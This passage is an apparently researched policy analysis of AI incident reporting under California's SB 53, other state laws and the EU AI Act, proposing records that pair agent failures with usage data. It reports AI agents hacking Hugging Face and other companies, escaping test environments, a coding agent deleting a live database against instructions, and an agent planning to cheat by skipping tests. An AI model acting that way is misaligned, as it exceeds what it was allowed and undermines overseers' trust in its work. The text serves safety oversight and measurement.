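OpenAI disclosed far more than SB 53 would have required. It published a technical report, allowed an outside investigation and notified the EU's AI Office. It is unclear whether EU law required it to do so. The breach did no physical damage, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's sense, so the case for a duty to report depends mostly on the Commission's non-binding guidance about cybersecurity. It also depends on which models took part. One was an internal model, and the other was a model that OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks the released model's involvement brought the incident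 within the EU's AI Act more naturally than the internal model's did.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Fischer and Presta write that the office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, describes a more limited step, in which the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

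OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software packages in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI therefore reported one incident but not another within a few months, under the same legal text, so a count of EU reports would have included only one of them.

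Other episodes became known just as haphazardly. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Anthropic was more forthcoming. According to Hoefer, the company itself told the government that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

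### Attempts to change SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53. The Hugging Face incident supports Wiener's view that SB 53 is too narrow. It doesn't show that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because that would have depended on SB 1047's definitions.

On 22 August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI had opposed the law before its models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

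In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those developers had recently reported. He could not change the definition by executive order because it is in a statute.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review can therefore cover which developers must report, but not what they must report.

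LawAI responded to the order with draft amendments. It objects that a foreign state could steal a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. Its main proposal is to make several events reportable whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or theft or alteration of them
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
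- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

LawAI prefers these categories because a developer can observe them. For example, a developer can establish that a model attacked another company's server without estimating the risk of catastrophe. Developers would still have some discretion, because "circumvention" could mean anything from an agent trying a second route after the first is blocked to a mass breakout. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers without either breaking the law.

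The amendments would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. LawAI expects more efficient training methods to produce models below that threshold that are more capable than today's frontier models. A fixed threshold would then exclude a growing share of the most capable models, much as the disengagement data excluded the most mature self-driving cars once they entered commercial service.

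On the day of Newsom's order, the AI policy research organisation GovAI reached similar conclusions in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara. The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

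The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a study led by Scott Singer and published on 10 November 2026, defends the approach behind SB 53. Developers know most about their models, so the law relies on them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while the government checks their claims. But the study concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which it predicts will become more frequent and more consequential. The government's ability to check is currently limited. LawAI points out that nothing in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

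*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, treats incident reporting as one part of the three states' wider transparency rules. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure before prescribing safety measures, but it applies less well to SB 53's incident reports, which only officials can read.

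California published the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards and let it order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the Legislature acts, the definition that excluded the Hugging Face incident remains in force.

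The governor's announcement referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If all of them became reportable, California would have about as many events as Pony AI's 43 disengagements over two years, which were too few and too uneven for any standard curve to fit well. The AI incidents would also be spread across several companies and many models.

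### How the AI rules compare with the car rules

| | Disengagement reports, 2014–2026 | Car rules since April 2026 | SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315, from 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Automated driving switched off because of a failure or for safety | System failure, stranded car, hard braking or crash | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with essentially the same definition | Serious incident |
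| **Severity** | No harm needed | No harm needed, except for crashes | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Essentially the same | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment; guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| **Exposure data** | Miles per car per month | Miles driven | None | No known requirement | None in the reporting duty |
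| **Frequency** | Yearly | Monthly or quarterly; crashes within five days | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Recipient** | DMV | DMV | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | State authorities | AI Office |
| **Publication** | All reports, once a year | Extent not specified | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | States could share confidential reports | Regulators may share information with US counterparts |

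The car rule collected frequent, mostly minor events and the miles driven, whereas the AI laws collect rare, severe events with no measure of use. An injury threshold like SB 53's would have excluded even the 13 takeovers in Google's first report that probably prevented crashes, because the drivers took over before anyone was hurt. California's separate collision rule required a report even for a scraped bumper, while SB 53's threshold for property damage alone is $1 billion.

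The two kinds of law have different purposes. The DMV was supervising tests it had authorised and could stop, so a steady record of small failures was useful to it. An emergency agency needs to hear about disasters, which thousands of minor reports could make harder to notice. SB 53's findings describe incident reports as a way to alert the authorities to threats and to monitor AI's effects after release, but the law's definition of an incident serves the first aim much better than the second.

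The rate of rare events is also hard to estimate. If California received no AI incident reports in a full year, the true average could still be as high as about three a year, at 95 percent confidence. Google alone reported 341 disengagements in its first filing, enough to estimate its average rate to within roughly 10 percent if the events were independent.

Without exposure data, meaning data on how much the models were used, even a clear increase in reports would be hard to interpret. Suppose developers reported 20 incidents in 2027 and 40 in 2028. The failure rate would have doubled if use of their models had not changed, remained the same if use had doubled, and halved if use had quadrupled.

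## What would a comparable AI report have to record?

To support forecasts, an AI report would have to pair a count of fairly frequent failures with a measure of use, as the disengagement reports paired takeovers and shutdowns with miles. Both are harder to define for AI, partly because nobody has the test driver's job of watching for trouble. The clearest candidates for both involve agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. An agent makes a tool call each time it uses other software to run a command, open a file or send a message.

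### Choosing the event

Five kinds of event could take the place of a disengagement.

| Event | Who or what detects it | Judgment needed | How a company could lower the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stops an agent | The user | A lot, because people stop agents for many reasons besides failure | Make stopping harder, or encourage users to let the agent finish |
| An automatic monitor halts an agent | Software that watches the agent's actions | Little for each halt, but engineers choose the monitor's threshold | Make the monitor less sensitive |
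| An agent makes an unauthorised tool call | Software that checks permissions | Little if the permissions are written rules, a lot if they depend on what the user meant | Give agents broader permissions |
| The developer rolls back a released model | The developer, and often its customers | A lot, because managers weigh the harm against cost and embarrassment | Patch the new version instead of restoring the old one |
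| Someone confirms that a safeguard failed | Testers, outside researchers or users | Some, because the developer decides what counts as confirmation | Test less, or leave reports unconfirmed |

The number of times people stop an agent is a poor measure of its failures, even though stopping an agent most resembles a driver's takeover. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. In another 45.7 percent they objected to its work, for example by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. Counting both would give about eleven times as many events as counting interruptions alone.

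The count also depends on who is using the agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupt about 5 percent of its steps and experienced users about 9 percent, although both groups use the same software, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers, found that people step in when an agent misunderstands the task, takes an unsuitable approach or changes more than they asked. Some of those misunderstandings presumably start with a vague request. Stepping in can even be a good sign. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that for most types of code change, projects were more likely to accept an agent's work when a person had intervened.

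Automatic monitors apply the same test to every user. *Wink* (2026) describes one that runs alongside a coding agent and corrects the agent when it departs from its instructions, such as by using the wrong tool. The agent recovered in 90 percent of conversations that needed one correction and about 80 percent of those that needed several. Each correction is logged automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report it. But the count depends on the monitor as well as the agent, and engineers will keep changing both. A report would need to include the monitor's version and threshold, and the results of tests in which engineers plant failures to see how many the monitor catches.

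For agents, the best event to record is probably the unauthorised tool call. It resembles the 272 failures that Google's cars detected for themselves, because permission software can log an attempt even when it blocks the action and nobody is harmed. But users give many instructions that never become written permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. If the agent's account had permission to delete databases, permission software would have logged the deletion as an ordinary call.

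The rule must also say what counts as one event. If an agent attempts a blocked action forty times during one task, it has made forty unauthorised calls, but a single fault probably caused them all. Counting affected tasks instead of calls would remove much of this clustering.

Rollbacks are too rare to support a rate, and they are responses to failures, so they belong in the record of what the developer did next. Safeguard failures matter more, since a safeguard may be all that prevents a model from helping someone make a weapon. The number of confirmed safeguard failures depends heavily on how many people are testing, so it needs to appear beside the number of tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents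 in ten evaluation runs. Ten runs are few, but repeating them on each new version would at least produce comparable figures.

### Failures that nobody sees

A chatbot has no test driver to notice and record its failures. If it gives a wrong answer and the user believes it, the failure leaves no record, and a user who does notice may close the window without reporting it. The recorded count is therefore the number of failures multiplied by the share that someone notices and reports. This count can fall because the model has improved or because people have stopped checking its answers.

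Even careful users check only part of what an agent does. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of those actions, such as reading a file of passwords, don't show up in the finished code.

Developers could estimate how many failures go unnoticed by having reviewers check a random sample of tasks against written criteria. If reviewers found 6 failures in 10,000 tasks, the estimated rate would be 0.6 per 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. This estimate wouldn't depend on anyone having complained. Reviewers will miss some failures too, but a fixed procedure makes their misses more consistent than those of millions of users.

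Random review also answers a serious objection to incident reporting, that it penalizes the companies that look hardest for failures. A company that installs better monitors or hires more testers will find more failures and appear less safe. Reviewing a larger random sample of tasks narrows the error bars on the failure rate but doesn't raise the expected rate. A regulator could compare companies on their random samples and use the counts from monitors and testers mainly to learn what is going wrong. Companies would still need to use the same criteria for what counts as a failure, and more thorough reviewers would still find more failures in the same tasks.

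Reviewing short tasks takes a modest amount of work. At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 830 hours, or roughly two people's working time for a quarter. Long agent tasks would take much longer to review. Baumann and colleagues used language models to classify their sessions after checking the models' labels against human ones, and a developer could do the same.

Processing reports also costs governments money. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks, though they think the benefits probably far exceed that. A quarterly table from each frontier developer should cost far less to process, because there are few such companies and they already produce much of the information for their own use.

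Privacy is a harder problem, since reviewers would be reading what people typed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the information they want from developers isn't personal, but they concede that detailed usage data could be. Developers could keep the conversations and report only totals. Anthropic has published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In a pilot described in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it also let groups at Stanford and Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR study how people use Claude. Neither project measured a failure rate for a regulator, but they suggest that privacy concerns don't have to rule out reviewing a sample. If some customers don't allow any review of their data, the report should give their share of total use, because their failures may differ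 from those of other customers.

### Measuring exposure

Developers can measure use in at least five ways, all of them uneven.

- **Conversations** are easy to count, but one may be a single question and another a day's work. The sessions in *SWE-chat* averaged about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls.
- **Tokens**, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, vary with the style of work. When agents wrote nearly all the code in a session, they typically used 2.7 million tokens per 100 lines that the programmer kept, about three times as many as when people and agents shared the writing.
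- **Tool calls** count an agent's opportunities to do something unauthorised. But reading a file and deleting a database each count as one call.
- **Task-hours**, the time an agent spends working, depend on its speed. If a new version finishes the same tasks in half the time, its failure rate per hour doubles even though it fails on no more tasks. Agents also delegate. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent passed at least one task to another agent, and five agents working for an hour could count as one hour or five.
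- **Active users** differ enormously. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but a person who asks a chatbot one question also counts as a user.

Miles also vary in difficulty, but a mile is a fixed length, whereas an update to an AI model can change how many tokens, tool calls or hours the same job takes. The amount of work each unit represents can therefore change along with the failure rate. A company could even lower its failure rate per token by making its model wordier.

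The best denominator for an incident rate depends on the type of event. A report would divide unauthorised tool calls by total tool calls, safeguard failures by attempts to break the safeguard, and failures found in a random review by tasks reviewed. Reporting each rate with a second denominator as well would show whether an apparent improvement depends on the choice of denominator.

Some developers can't supply these numbers. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, other companies run the model, and the developer may never learn how much people use it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting usage data from the companies that host models.

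Developers may also object that exposure figures are trade secrets, since total tool calls would show competitors how fast a product is growing. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided the government protects it. But outside statisticians couldn't use figures that only the government sees.

One compromise would be to file exact exposure in confidence and publish it only as an index, with the first quarter set to 100. The index would show how use changed without revealing the amount. That is enough to fit a reliability growth curve, which needs only the relative amount of use in each period. Outsiders could follow each company's progress but couldn't compare failure rates between companies. Exact failure rates couldn't be published beside failure counts, because anyone could divide the counts by the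 rates to recover the exposure.

### The record proposed by Pan and colleagues

Pan and colleagues, whose analysis cast doubt on Waymo's improvement, argue that statisticians could apply the same methods to AI agents if developers kept suitable records. Each record would include:

- an event defined in advance, such as an unsafe tool call or a departure from a closed test environment
- exposure, in task-hours or tool calls
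- the version of the model, along with settings such as its memory and the rules that limit its actions
- the tools available to it
- the severity of the failure
- the corrective action

Defining the event in advance prevents a company from deciding after a bad quarter that some failures don't count. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns national security, would have AI providers take steps to define their incidents beforehand. That would keep each company's record consistent, but different companies could choose different definitions. The regulator would have to write the definition to make companies' records comparable.

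The definition of a failure should also exclude cases where a system is right to stop or ask for help. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and does either. If these pauses counted as failures, developers would have a reason to train their agents to continue anyway, just as counting takeovers gave companies a reason to discourage drivers from taking over as a precaution.

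The report should include the model's version and tools, because a model that can only read files is a different system from the same model with permission to delete them. It should also include corrective actions, because in reliability growth models, failure rates fall because of repairs. For AI, a repair might mean retraining the model or narrowing its permissions. If the report dates each repair, an analyst can compare failure rates before and after it.

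Pan and colleagues also want records to include the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But penalising a model for such reasoning during training can teach it to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore have access to the reasoning, but reports should not count suspicious passages as events, because a company could lower the count by training the model to write more innocently without changing what it does.

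### Causes without rates

Most public information about AI failures consists of accounts of individual incidents. Pan and colleagues conclude that, without exposure data, such accounts can be used to list causes of failure but not to estimate a failure rate. The three best-known collections relevant to agents confirm this.

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. That is a 55 percent increase, but nobody knows how much the use of AI grew over the same period. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* warns against estimating probabilities from the database, because the number of AI systems in use is unknown and some incidents go unreported. Journalists are also more likely to cover serious harm, so the database can't show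 how often AI failures hurt people. Of the 72 reliability failures that researchers identified in its entries up to October 2021, 29, or 40 percent, involved deaths or injuries.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses machine learning to find AI incidents in the news. Its monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, nearly as many each month as the AI Incident Database recorded all year, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's count is higher partly because it includes hazards, events that could have led to harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that incident collections use different definitions and share no standard format, and that nobody independently checks whether they are complete. Simon Mylius, a researcher who works on classifying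 the AI Incident Database's reports, told TIME that noise in media reports makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets".

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to the record that Pan and colleagues want. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, and it distinguishes actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. But Kumar and colleagues say that its records can't be used to calculate failure rates, because the counts depend on who publishes. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 percent involved actual harm. When they excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share rose to 40 percent.

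The registry also shows how easily such data could mislead. In those 336 cases, harm occurred in 8 percent of the records about simple assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents. This nearly sevenfold gap could overstate the danger added by autonomy, because many records about assistants came from researchers who had found a weakness before anyone exploited it, while records about autonomous agents more often came from real accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for this difference, the shares for all levels of autonomy were between 34 and 45 percent.

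Better curation can't fill every gap. The registry's field for the tools each agent could use is blank in all 487 records. Developers usually have that information, but the public sources don't include it.

These collections are more useful for deciding which events developers should report. The registry includes 92 failures that no attacker provoked, and 87 of them caused harm. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a standard set of security tests for agents, involve an attacker's hidden instructions. A developer that counted only successful attacks would miss failures like the database deletion on Replit.

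### The CSET and California proposals

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a standard form for mandatory reports that would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that aren't apparent when a company files its report. An earlier CSET proposal would combine mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

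This would produce much better accounts of individual incidents, including several of the details that Pan and colleagues want. It would not produce an incident rate, because the main components describe what happened in an incident, not how much use occurred without one. An investigative agency would help most with rare, serious events, where a good explanation is more useful than a count.

The California report, written by a working group that Governor Newsom commissioned in 2024, says that a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports and who receives the reports. It separately recommends regularly publishing data on how much people use AI models. A 2024 index of 14 leading developers' openness gave them their lowest average score, 15 percent, for information about such downstream effects. The working group asked for data on both incidents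 and usage but did not propose combining them into a failure rate.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of reportable harm, because broad definitions elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among trivial ones. A forecasting record should also use a narrow definition, but it needn't be limited to severe events. For example, a definition as narrow as "a tool call outside the written permissions for the task" could still produce hundreds of events in a quarter.

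They also warn that companies and individuals often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with adverse reactions to vaccines. Two remedies are confidentiality and a safe harbour, which protects those who report from some penalties. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems, and the nonprofit MITRE opened a site in April 2025 where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and anonymity as separate choices. A regulator could therefore require reports and still keep the names of those who file them confidential.

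The California report suggests exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would skew the data, because the developers that qualified would probably be among the most careful. The remaining reports would overrepresent less careful developers, as California's car data overrepresented less mature systems.

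### An invented quarterly report

The following report covers an imaginary coding agent in the first quarter of 2027. It defines the event as a tool call outside the written permissions for a task, counted once per task however often the agent repeats it. The permission software blocks most of these calls and only raises an alert for the rest.

| Field | Version 3.1, 1 January to 14 February | Version 3.2, 15 February to 31 March |
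|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 million | 10 million |
| Tool calls | 400 million | 600 million |
| Task-hours | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| Tools | Command line, file editing, web access | Same |
| Permission software | Release 12 | Release 12 |
| Tasks with an unauthorised tool call | 480 | 420 |
| – blocked | 468 | 413 |
| – took effect, but someone reversed it | 11 | 7 |
| – caused lasting damage | 1 | 0 |
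| Tasks reviewed at random | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| – unauthorised actions that the software had missed | 6 | 5 |
| Corrective action | Retrained the model to stop after a blocked call; released as version 3.2 | None |

The rate of logged events fell 42 percent, from 1.2 to 0.7 per million tool calls. Per task-hour it fell only 27 percent, because version 3.2 makes more tool calls in an hour. The agent improved on both measures, at least at avoiding calls that the permission software recognises as unauthorised. The permission software and the available tools stayed the same, so the company didn't get this result by loosening the rules.

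The random review looked for actions the software had missed, such as deleting files the user had asked to keep. Six such actions in 10,000 tasks would mean about 4,800 across all of version 3.1's tasks, ten times the number the software logged. The difference between version 3.1's six and version 3.2's five is far too small to show whether version 3.2 did better. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent improvement, the company would need to review about 250,000 tasks from each version, which would be practical only if software did most of the reading.

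An auditor could check much of this report without publishing anyone's conversations. The auditor could compare the exposure figures with billing records, which the company has its own reasons to keep accurate, re-examine part of the random sample, and plant some unauthorised calls to see whether they reach the log.

The public version could give the event counts, severities and corrective actions in full, but report tool calls only as an index, with 100 for version 3.1 and 150 for version 3.2. Readers could then calculate the 42 percent fall themselves without learning how many calls the company's customers made.

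## What would distort a forecast made from AI incident reports?

A new definition of an incident, heavier use or better monitoring can change the number of incident reports even if the AI system is no more or less reliable. A reliability growth model fitted to the reports would show this as a change in the system. Real changes to the system can also distort a forecast, because growth models assume that engineers repair one system fault by fault, whereas developers often replace the whole AI model.

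Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its environment keeps changing. The argument is strong for agents in general but weaker for one product and one narrow kind of failure, such as a tool call outside written permissions, because the developer can at least settle what counts as a failure and measure how much the product is used.

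### A narrower definition

Suppose an AI system fails 10 times a month, and neither its usage nor its reliability changes. For six months its developer reports every failure. The regulator then narrows the definition of a reportable failure, and only 6 of the 10 monthly failures still qualify.

| Period | True failures | Reports filed | Reports forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 60 | 60 | – |
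| Months 7–12 | 60 | 36 | – |
| Months 13–24 | 120 | 72 | 58 |

The forecast comes from a power law, μ(t) = a t^b. The curve passes exactly through the cumulative counts of 60 reports at six months and 96 at twelve if

b = ln(96 ÷ 60) ÷ ln(12 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.68

The exponent is below 1, so an analyst would conclude that the system is improving. On this curve, each doubling of time multiplies the cumulative count by 1.6. The forecast total is therefore about 154 by month 24, or 58 more reports in the second year. But 72 reports arrive that year, from 120 true failures. The analyst might then decide that the system had got worse, although it hadn't changed in two years.

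A broader definition has the opposite effect. If the developer reported 6 of its 10 monthly failures in the first half-year and all 10 in the second, the exponent would be about 1.42. The curve would predict 160 reports for the following year, but the developer would file 120. SB 53 reports could show this pattern if California's Legislature widens the definition of a critical safety incident, as state officials recommended in November 2026.

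Benchmark scores can similarly change when researchers correct the benchmark. τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, originally had 50 airline tasks, but researchers later found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues scored agents on only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents.

Freezing the definition to fix this problem can leave new kinds of failure uncounted. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. In mid-2026, a pre-release version deteriorated so badly that reviewers' average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but its scores on a fixed nine-part checklist barely moved. A forecaster who had only the checklist would have seen almost no sign of the decline.

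When a definition has to change, the developer could count failures under both versions for a while. In the invented example, the developer would count about 30 failures under the old definition in three months, and 18 of them would also meet the new one. The analyst could then estimate that 60 percent of failures under the old definition meet the new one, and convert the second year's 72 reports into 120 under the old definition.

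Thirty failures give only a rough estimate of that share, with a 95 percent range of about 42 to 75 percent, so the converted total could be from 96 to 171. The share may also change later with the mix of failures. A rough conversion is still much better than none, and California left forecasters without one when it replaced disengagement reports with no overlap period.

### Heavier use

If reports rise from 20 to 30 a quarter while use doubles, the count is up by half but the failure rate is down by a quarter:

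(30 ÷ 20) ÷ 2 = 0.75

With so few reports, the fall could also be due to chance. If failures are independent, the 95 percent range for the change in the rate runs from a 57 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. With 200 and 300 reports, the range would be a fall of 10 to 37 percent, which would be good evidence of improvement.

The interview agent is a real case of a count and a rate moving in different directions. From May to September 2026, complaints about interviews rose by about 4 percent a month, which is small enough to be due to chance. The number of interviews roughly doubled, and complaints per interview fell by about 7 percent a month. Zhang and Esposito had to estimate the number of interviews from job postings, so the 7 percent figure is approximate.

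They also compared interview complaints with the tickets applicants filed about technical issues through the same support system. Complaints fell by about 10 percent a month relative to those tickets, a calculation that didn't require the number of interviews. An AI developer that wanted to keep its exposure secret could publish a similar ratio. But if technical problems became more common for an unrelated reason, the ratio would fall even if the agent had not improved.

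Future use is easier to predict for a fleet of test cars, whose owner decides how far they drive, than for an AI product, whose use depends on its customers. If use triples when the forecaster expected it to double, there will be 50% more reports than forecast, even if the failure rate stays the same.

### Better monitoring

Suppose an agent takes 100 unauthorised actions a month and its monitor catches 30 percent of them. If an upgraded monitor catches 60 percent, reports double from 30 to 60 with no change in the agent. If the developer also reduces unauthorised actions to 80, reports still rise from 30 to 48, a 60 percent increase even though the agent takes 20 percent fewer unauthorised actions.

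Engineers can estimate the share of failures each monitor catches by planting some deliberately. If the old monitor catches 60 of 200 planted failures and the new one catches 120, the analyst can divide the old monitor's failure count by 0.3 and the new one's by 0.6. The corrected counts may still be too low, because engineers plant the kinds of failure they can think of, and a monitor is probably more likely to catch those than the kinds nobody expected.

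Human reviewers can distort a trend as much as software can. A second reviewer joined the interview agent's evaluation in May 2026 and scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first, so the average raw score showed almost no trend from March to August. After adjusting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

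The otherwise stricter reviewer flagged critical failures, the company's term for the most serious problems, 2.2 percentage points less often than his colleague within the same batches. The raw critical-failure rate fell by 1.16 points a month. After adjustment for the reviewer, it fell by 0.78 points a month, and chance could explain that smaller fall. About a third of the apparent progress on critical failures therefore came from a change of reviewers.

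Faults in the recordings may have added false failures to the data. When an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a software defect could start a new recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer watching the new recording might have blamed the agent for lost data or for sound that didn't match the picture.

Zhang and Esposito recommend that at least one reviewer score part of every batch and that two reviewers score some of the same material. They would apply the same rule to AI judges, treating each new version as a new reviewer. A developer could run the old and new versions on the same sample before switching. Overlap can't reveal a shift that all reviewers share, such as a gradual rise in their expectations of an agent.

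Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating the Agent Incident Registry's yearly totals as a trend in risk, because the counts depend on who publishes. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures account for 285 of the records, and only 5 of those involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. If security researchers published more in a given year, the total would rise and the share of harmful events would fall, even if agents had not changed.

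### Replacing the model

Retraining works as a repair when the fix is narrow, such as teaching an agent to stop after a blocked tool call. A new model is a replacement even if the product keeps its name, because it has its own faults and may lack many of the old ones. Pan and colleagues say that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid after the model, prompt or tools change.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) had agents repair planted faults, using the same tasks and settings for every model. It sorted 1,948 failures into classes, such as never declaring the job finished or making changes without permission. The pattern of failures differed between combinations of a model and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, but the experiment didn't isolate the model's contribution. A forecaster would have the same difficulty separating the model's effect from the harness's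 whenever a developer changed both in one release.

Newer models have improved more in some respects than in others. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. Recent models broke rules less often in customer-service tasks and were better at judging their own chances of success. They were only slightly more consistent across repeated runs of a task, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer-service test, and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistance.

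These results come from benchmark tasks, with one harness for each benchmark, and they don't include later models such as GPT-6. They are still a reason not to extend one curve across several models. For the same series of releases, a forecast fitted to rule violations would have predicted improvement, while one fitted to inconsistent results would have predicted very little improvement.

In one release on 12 April 2026, the company gave the interview agent a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a heavily revised prompt. The release apparently improved conversation structure but made critical failures more common. Their estimated rate rose from 2.8 percent in late March to 6.3 percent in early May, then fell to 2.5 percent by 10 August. The recording defect or a change in the applicants may explain part of the rise.

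A forecast from that record depends heavily on which month the analyst starts from. If the rate kept falling at the same percentage pace as it did after the May peak, it would be about 1 percent by November. Assuming a steady trend from March to August would instead give about 2.3 percent.

The usual remedy is to include the version as a variable, for example in the trend formula that Pan and colleagues fitted to the car data:

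expected reports = use × e^(α + βt + γ)

α and β again set the starting rate and the trend, and γ takes a separate value for each version. A version with γ = 0.69 fails about twice as often as the reference version. Separate γ values let an analyst measure a jump between versions without mistaking it for a trend.

The analyst can estimate γ for a version that nobody has used only from how much earlier replacements changed the failure rate. If five replacements multiplied the rate by 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.7, the 95 percent range for the next multiplier would run from about 0.2 to 2.7, even though four of the five were improvements. The next model could cut failures by four-fifths or nearly triple them, and this range assumes that it will resemble its predecessors.

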